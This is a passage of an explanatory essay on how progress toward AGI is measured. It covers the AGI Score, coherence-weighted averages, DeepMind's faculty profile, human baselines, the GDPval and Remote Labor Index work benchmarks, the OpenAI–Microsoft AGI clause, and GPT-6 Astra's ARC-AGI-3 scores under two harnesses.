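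The all-or-nothing rules can hide a lot of progress. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report results on part of SPACE, one of the five visual reasoning tests. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, but the improvement earned no points because both scores were below 80%. GPT-5 also hallucinated on more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions. Cutting that rate to 6% would earn no points, but cutting it to 4% would earn four.

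A score of 57% therefore means that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that it had 57% of an educated adult's ability or that developers had done 57% of the work. Khoja and Hiscott's summary that AI is "already halfway to AGI" is easy to misread in this way.

The rules prevent superhuman skill from inflating the total. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, and a system that proved famous open theorems would also get ten. The capped scores that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used for Atari have the same effect.

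### Equal weights and the sum

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth and because nobody knows how important each one is in a machine. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. But the score also depends on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten concern memory. If testers averaged GPT-5's results on those three and counted them as one ability, leaving eight abilities of equal weight, its score would rise from 57% to 65%.

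A bigger problem is that adding up the points can hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with nine perfect abilities and one at zero, which scores 90%. If the missing ability is memory storage, they write, the system has a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different counting rule. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

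average(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the system's scores on the ten abilities, as shares of full marks. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, a separate formula replaces this one and gives the geometric mean. The result is the harmonic mean at p = −1 and approaches the lowest score as p becomes very negative. Fourati calculated the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averaged the results into one coherence score.

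The table gives Fourati's results for the two models, with two invented systems for comparison. Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.

| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 25% | 0% | 38% |
| All ten abilities at 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

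In the last two rows, a mediocre system with no gaps scores slightly higher on coherence than one that is perfect at everything except one ability. The mediocre system is also close to the plain meaning of "subhuman AGI". Whether it is the more general of the two depends on how badly the other system's single failure would impair the rest of its work.

The geometric means for GPT-5 and the third system depend on an arbitrary constant. A true geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaced each zero with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with a hundredth would give about 39%, and a billionth about 8%. No memory test could reliably distinguish a hundredth of full marks from a billionth, so these differences come entirely from the formula. The coherence score is also partly affected, because it averages over this region.

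For the same reason, the coherence score rises sharply when a zero score improves. Fourati considered a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differed only in scoring 30% for memory storage instead of 0%. Its ordinary mean would rise by three points, to 61%, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%.

Fourati supported the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than the ordinary mean of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% was likewise close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have different meanings and the result depends on which test is used for comparison. GPT-5's 70.8% on SPACE would support the ordinary mean instead.

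Fourati's stronger argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits what a system can do with the others. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part. But they also describe how developers work around such weaknesses, using what they call "capability contortions". A model that cannot store memories can keep a long record of earlier work in its context, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. They argue that a long context comes to require a lot of computation and eventually fails on work lasting days or weeks. Strengths can still partly make up for weaknesses, and neither the sum nor the minimum captures this.

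The choice of average also matters less for defining AGI than for measuring progress towards it. A system scores 100% only with full marks in all ten abilities, so no strength can offset a weakness. At a lower threshold, strengths can make up for some weaknesses. Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later addition to his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A system with no memory storage could not score above 95%, but a system could reach 96% while scoring zero on the hallucination test.

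### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists validated these tests on people. A short puzzle test is useful for assessing people because those who do well on it tend to do well on many other mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI, so they use Raven's matrices only to test abstract reasoning, not to estimate overall intelligence.

Even that narrower reading is doubtful when the puzzles are pictures. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on the matrices when given a description in words, and then did better than most people. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse, though a person would hardly notice the change. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models mainly had trouble seeing the puzzles, not reasoning about them. A tester would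 therefore misdiagnose a low score on the picture version as weak reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly solve this by splitting the points between pictures and words.

People and AI systems differ more deeply in how their knowledge depends on memory. People acquire general knowledge by storing what they experience, so someone who knows a lot of history must have a working long-term memory. GPT-5 scored nine out of ten for knowledge and zero for storage, because it acquired its knowledge during training and could not add to it afterwards. Very few people outside hospitals have this profile, so a model built from correlations between ordinary people's test scores can't be used to judge how serious it is in a machine.

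Some tests also have no close human equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues award three points for generating images and videos, which they relate to the human ability to form mental images. They acknowledge that a person usually needs tools to produce a complicated picture, while a program computes one directly, and they use the test as a proxy for imagination.

A further risk is that developers train a model on the test questions or very similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions to see whether the score drops. People can also practise for intelligence tests, but they cannot read every published version beforehand.

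The battery is still useful. A system that cannot remember a phone number from one day to the next has a real limitation, whatever the test measures in people. The results are more trustworthy as a list of what a system can and cannot do than as measurements of underlying abilities that would predict its performance on other tasks.

### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also chose ten items, but their list is quite different. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once.

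Mathematics and reading each make up a tenth of the AGI Score, but neither is among DeepMind's ten faculties. Social cognition is one of those faculties, but the AGI Score allots only two points out of 100 to the test of understanding other people's beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed ten points, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it also depends on hardware and network connections. Psychology can supply well-studied tasks, but researchers still have to decide how much each one matters.

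The DeepMind protocol has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of those adults whom the system outperforms.

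A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues do not name either profile as the threshold for AGI.

They say that lagging behind people on even one faculty would clearly show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence. If "behind people" means below the median, most people would fail too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median on all of them would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to one in 11. A system that beats the median on nine faculties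 and narrowly misses it on the tenth has a more even profile than most of the people it is compared with. A bar somewhat below the median on every faculty would better describe the breadth of an ordinary person.

The paper presents the framework with three profiles of hypothetical systems but no results for real ones. Burnell and colleagues wrote that existing tests left large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academics to build private tests for these areas.

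Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on what to test. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, instead of trying to isolate the model. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a result for the bare model would not show how the product performs in use. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on its harness (the software around it), as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

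Suppose a chatbot saves notes after each session and reads them before the next. Burnell and colleagues would test it with its notes, and it might remember the plot of a story quite well. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, a tester could treat the notes as an external tool and switch them off, and the chatbot would then score zero. The first result is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the product, and the second to a researcher who wants to know what the model itself has learned to do.

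Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that people in the comparison group get the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz then tests how well the people and the system can search.

### Human baselines as measurements

The human side of these comparisons needs as much care as the machine side. Hendrycks and colleagues name one baseline, the well-educated adult, but they published no AGI Score for a group of such adults. They took the pass marks from many existing tests, and these imply very different people:

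| Test in the AGI Score | Requirement for full marks | How this compares with people |
|---|---|---|
| AP science exams | Top mark in two subjects | Often about the top fifth of exam-takers in each subject |
| Raven's matrices | 90th percentile | Top tenth of a human population |
| Listing ideas quickly | Level of a typical well-educated adult | Typical |
| SPACE (visual reasoning) | Above 80% | Below the human average of 88.9% on part of the test |

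The mathematics points also require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, which most graduates in other subjects could not do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, not just someone with a degree. Few people would score that high. A model at 57% may therefore be closer to a typical graduate than it appears from its score, or further away if graduates do well on the parts it fails. Settling this would require giving the whole battery to a sample of graduates.

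The choice of people can greatly change an AI system's score relative to humans. In the Atari game Seaquest, switching the human baseline from a beginner to a professional tester cut one program's score from about 1,160% of human level to 1.3%. Each baseline was a single person, so the scores cannot show how much human players vary.

A percentile needs a much larger sample. If a system is exactly at the human median and testers recruit 25 people, chance alone could easily put it anywhere from about the 30th to the 70th percentile. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to about the 47th to the 53rd. High percentiles are even harder to measure. If a system is truly at the 99th percentile, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that nobody in a sample of 100 will beat it, and testers might conclude that it was better than all humans. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's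 best score partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

Testing more people does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. AP exam-takers are mostly teenagers who chose an advanced course, so their top fifth is a poor guide to adults in general. A representative sample avoids this problem but is less useful for specialised skills, as the translation example showed for DeepMind's levels.

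Human scores also depend on effort, and people who are paid the same whatever they score have little reason to try hard. Suppose a fifth of the participants click at random on a test with four options per question and score 25%, while the rest average 90%. The mean is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25, or 77%. A system that scores 80% beats this "human average" but does worse than the typical person who tried. Paying for correct answers would help, as would including a few very easy questions to identify people who are answering carelessly. Using the median would also help, because a minority of careless participants moves it much less than the mean.

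Finally, people and AI systems should take the test under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask for identical instructions, worked examples, answer formats and tools. They do not specify equal time or an equal number of attempts, though both can change the result. An AI system may answer in seconds or work on one puzzle for hours. It can also give very different answers when it repeats a task, so a tester who reports the best of ten runs should also let people try ten times.

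## Paid professional work as the yardstick

Mental tests measure abilities rather than the finished work that employers pay for. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), which would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. His examples ranged from computer programmer and financial examiner to housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. He argued for general systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than a special program for each.

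A system that did every job acceptably, but slightly worse than the people now doing it, would fully pass Nilsson's test but completely fail OpenAI's. It would also fit the plain meaning of "subhuman AGI".

Nilsson included physical jobs, but the charter's wording leaves unclear whether they count. Neither standard specifies which workers to compare the system with, and a trainee accountant is easier to outperform than a partner in the firm. Neither mentions cost, so a system could meet the charter's definition while costing ten times as much as the people it outperforms. OpenAI has also defined AGI without mentioning work, describing it in *Our vision for the future of AGI* as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

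### GDPval: office tasks judged by professionals

OpenAI researchers made many of these choices explicit in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark named after gross domestic product (GDP). They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify tasks as digital or not.

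This produced 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include software developers, lawyers, concierges and registered nurses. The nursing tasks cover only computer work, so a perfect score on them would not mean that a system could do a nurse's job.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. At least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the published results come from a subset of 220.

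Other professionals from the same occupation scored each system by reading the request and ranking the unlabelled results, one produced by a person and at least one by a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a result, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Agreement between pairs of graders averaged 71%.

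The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders judged as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The model is a little further from equality with professionals than this figure suggests, because ties count as successes. Two equally good professionals who tied in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly would each score 60%. Ties would not meet the charter's requirement to "outperform."

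Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the cost of using a model. In one scenario, a professional asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − model's win rate) × professional's time

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons.

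- Without review: 404 / 4.5 = about 90 times faster.
- With review: 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12 times faster.

GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so using it this way would take longer than doing the work by hand. The formula underestimates the models' usefulness by assuming that the professional redoes every task the model did not win. But it also leaves out the harm from rare but disastrous mistakes, which would lower the estimate.

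### The Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects include a 3D model of an engagement ring with its stone changed, a one-minute animated advertisement, a set of apartment plans and a browser game.

Each project comes with the client's files, the freelancer's finished work and, usually, its price and the time it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

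Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent's work passed if it satisfied the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would be likely to accept it. Evaluators did not penalise small flaws that the freelancer's work shared. The majority of three evaluations decided the result, and evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

The best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluations took only 11 minutes on average, partly because many failures were obvious. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, with some in more than one category. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

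### Why the two results were so far apart

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but passed 1.7% of the freelance projects. Both papers appeared in October 2025 and tested three of the same models, so a difference in models cannot explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelancers in 23 categories of work |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
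| Common outputs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Requirement for success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The evidence that longer tasks are harder for models is mixed. On GDPval, the models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the freelance projects, however, newer models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update on the index. The models still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

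The kind of output probably matters more. To make an animation or a building plan, an agent has to operate visual software, notice what looks wrong and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their work this way. GDPval also has some video and design tasks, and agents showed the same weakness even on its ordinary documents. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and inspect them, and improved its harness, the share of runs in which it looked at its work rose from 15% to 97%. The new prompt raised its win rate by five percentage points.

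Both requirements for success compare the system with a paid professional, so they are more alike than the scores suggest. Changing this requirement could still change the GDPval result substantially. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing work. The experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and the rest acceptable or, in 23% of ratings, better than the professional's. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if those ratings are typical, no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use. If success required only usable work, its score would rise from 39% to at least 82%.

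GDPval omits tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software, or drawing on knowledge that is hard to write down. It also gives the model the full context, although finding out what a client wants is often part of a job. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, and GPT-5 did worse.

Mazeika and colleagues likewise excluded teamwork and projects that require contact with the client. But they also removed content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes the index more sensitive to progress on the remaining work, but its score underestimates how much freelance work AI can do. If the missing categories were a fifth of all the work, an agent that passed 80% of them and 2.5% of the rest would pass 18% overall (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 2.5).

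GDPval left out work that was hard for models, while the Remote Labor Index left out work that was easy for them. Both also exclude manual jobs, such as Nilsson's example of a roofer's helper, so neither result is a good estimate of the share of all economically valuable work that models can do.

### Results since 2025

Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 83% on GDPval, according to the website Argus Report. On the Remote Labor Index, the earlier GPT-5.2 passed 2.5% of freelance projects and the later GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. In March, a reader could have concluded that AI already matched professionals at most work or that it could do almost none, depending on whether they relied on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index.

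The latest results for the index come from the Center for AI Safety and, for the last four models below, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

| Model | Share of projects passed |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
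| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Part of the increase comes from better test conditions. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and the computer-use agent had a default limit of one hour. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and gave the agents more than 30 professional programs, plus a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The center did not separate the effects of these improvements from those of better models.

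The budget also rose, to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. These are limits, not averages, but $150 is not far below the $200 that a client paid for the median project. A definition based on economic value can therefore no longer ignore cost.

The choice of judge can also change a score severalfold. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it produced the right overall pass rate for four earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' 6.3%. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture should have been based on was crude and untextured. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model in design software.

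Even the newest systems can fall short of what a particular employer wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Three ways to count most of the work

Fable 5.2's 41.3% is less than half of the projects, but it could still represent more than half of the hours or the money. The charter does not specify which of these "most" refers to. The invented example below shows how much this matters. An office has 100 tasks of three kinds:

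| Kind of task | Number | Hours each | Pay per hour | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reports | 60 | 1 | $20 | **60%** | 20% | 10% |
| Data checks | 30 | 6 | $20 | 30% | **60%** | 30% |
| Legal reviews | 10 | 6 | $120 | 10% | 20% | **60%** |

Suppose short reports make up most of the tasks in paid professional work, data checks take most of the hours, and legal reviews earn most of the wages. A system that outperformed people at only one of these would be a specialist, but it could qualify as AGI if its maker chose whether to weight the work by tasks, hours or wages.

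GDPval uses wages to select occupations but then gives every occupation the same number of tasks. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges $1.8 billion, yet each group supplies 30 tasks. Just seven of the 44 occupations account for about 53% of the wages:

- general and operations managers
- registered nurses
- software developers
- financial managers
- lawyers
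- accountants and auditors
- customer service representatives.

Those seven occupations account for most of the wages, so a system that failed in them and outperformed people in the other 37 would cover 84% of the occupations but less than half of the wages.

Mazeika and colleagues reported how many freelance projects each model passed and how much those projects were worth, and the two measures rank some models differently. Grok 4 passed 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 passed 1.7%, but GPT-5's projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858. The whole set was worth $143,991, so each model earned less than 1% of the total. Each passed only four or five projects, so one expensive project can reverse the order.

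How much of the work a test appears to cover also depends on how finely the tester divides that work. The 220 tasks in GDPval's public subset cover 26 of the 41 general work activities (63%) in O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations, but only 208 of the 1,470 more specific tasks (14%) that Patwardhan and colleagues counted there. Mazeika and colleagues rejected O\*NET for their test, partly because it includes activities as generic as reading materials to decide what to do.

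Another problem with wages is that automation can change them. Suppose a system takes over the legal reviews in the invented office and the price falls from $120 to $6 an hour. The reviews' share of the total value would fall from 60% to 7%, so the system would no longer be doing most of the economically valuable work, only because its own success had lowered the price. A tester can avoid this by fixing prices in advance, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they valued each project at the price the freelancer had charged or, in some cases, had estimated to be fair.

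### When money depended on the definition

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer. OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. Under a less demanding definition, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's newest systems sooner.

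The charter's wording was too vague to settle a dispute over such a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of generality. A specialist program that discovered profitable drugs could pass, and a general system that its maker gave away would fail. Profit also depends on costs as well as ability. A system that brought in $150 billion and cost $60 billion to run would make a profit of $90 billion, which is below the threshold. Cheaper electricity and chips could raise its profit above the threshold without any improvement in its abilities.

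In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

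The panel took the final decision away from a company that would gain from a favourable answer. But the announcement did not include a task set, a baseline or a pass mark, so the experts would have had to choose them. Their choice of tasks could have changed their conclusion, because in results from that same month the best model was close to professional level on GDPval but nowhere near it on the freelance projects.

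In April 2026 the companies removed the trigger, announcing that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032. OpenAI also published new principles that month, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* described as shifting the focus from developing AGI to AI's effects on society and the economy. When Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the payments no longer depended on whether it had.

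## GPT-6 Astra and the AGI claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time. He added, "I think it might be about this model." Axios reported that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

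Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote in a post on X that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. TNW (2026) pointed out that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Huang had made a similar announcement in March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) compared the March announcement with research papers that disagreed.

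The AGI Society objected on 10 September that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman did post on launch day that the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", as Information Age reported.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. In 2019, Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it becomes. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task with more practice or data, so a high score may show only how much preparation it had.

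The Atari results illustrate the difference between skill and learning efficiency. Agent57 eventually beat the human tester at Skiing, but it needed about 180,000 times as much practice.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The first two versions of the test used static puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation later suspected that developers' models had trained on many similar puzzles. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the correct codes in the ARC data but had not been mentioned in the prompt.

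The third version is a set of 135 interactive games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. 110 of the games are private, and the foundation designed these to be harder than the public ones and different from them.

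The score depends on how many actions a system needs to finish a level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system can score slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline, but the extra credit cannot make up for levels it never finished. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

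Under this rule, a system that finishes a game can score lower than one that does not. Suppose one system plays the first three of five levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. Another system finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people on each, and scores 25%.

The human baseline comes from members of the public in San Francisco, who each had one attempt at a game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that any one person could solve them all.

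For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people finished. If four of the ten people finish a level, in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 60. A system that takes 60 actions scores 100%, although it did better than seven of the ten people who tried. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical person who finished the level, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person who tried it.

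When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 private games with two harnesses (the software around the model). Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model decides what to write in its visible notes and has to rely on them in later turns. Under this harness, Astra loses its hidden reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

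ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | **99.9%** | $18,817 |
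| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | **62.7%** | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while low effort moves some of that work into hidden reasoning, which the harness discards.

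The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same interface. The Provider Adapter better reflects what a customer can do with Astra. It is arguably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered their own reasoning between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

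Comparing scores from the two different harnesses is misleading. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's. According to a footnote in OpenAI's post, its harness changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

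The foundation originally planned to keep harnesses out of its official scores. In early tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores from specially designed harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the harnesses' designers. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which uses general features available to any developer and worked across 55 games that OpenAI had not seen. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

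Astra may not be the only model that can do this with a suitable harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. TNW does not specify whether those levels were public or private, which matters because a developer can tailor a harness to the public games.

OpenAI also reports the best score from any effort level. Its draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter's result at maximum effort, while the published post gave the 99.9% from high effort. The difference is trivial here, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised the wider practice of re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves, which they call "benchmaxxing".

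Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published on 8 October, reported warnings that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account does not support that explanation for ARC-AGI-3, where the two sets of runs differed mainly in how much the model could remember.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, but it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

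Besides actions, the foundation considered other resources that learning uses, namely data, time, computing power and risk, but it chose actions as a single measure that allows a direct comparison with people. A system can therefore examine thousands of possible moves before each action without lowering its score.

People still cost far less than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

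The action count also leaves out everything the model learned before the game began. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher quoted by Musser, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. Astra needed less experience of each new game than people did, but it had been trained on vastly more text than they had read. The phrase "as efficiently as a human can" does not specify whether to count only experience of the game or earlier training as well.

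ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

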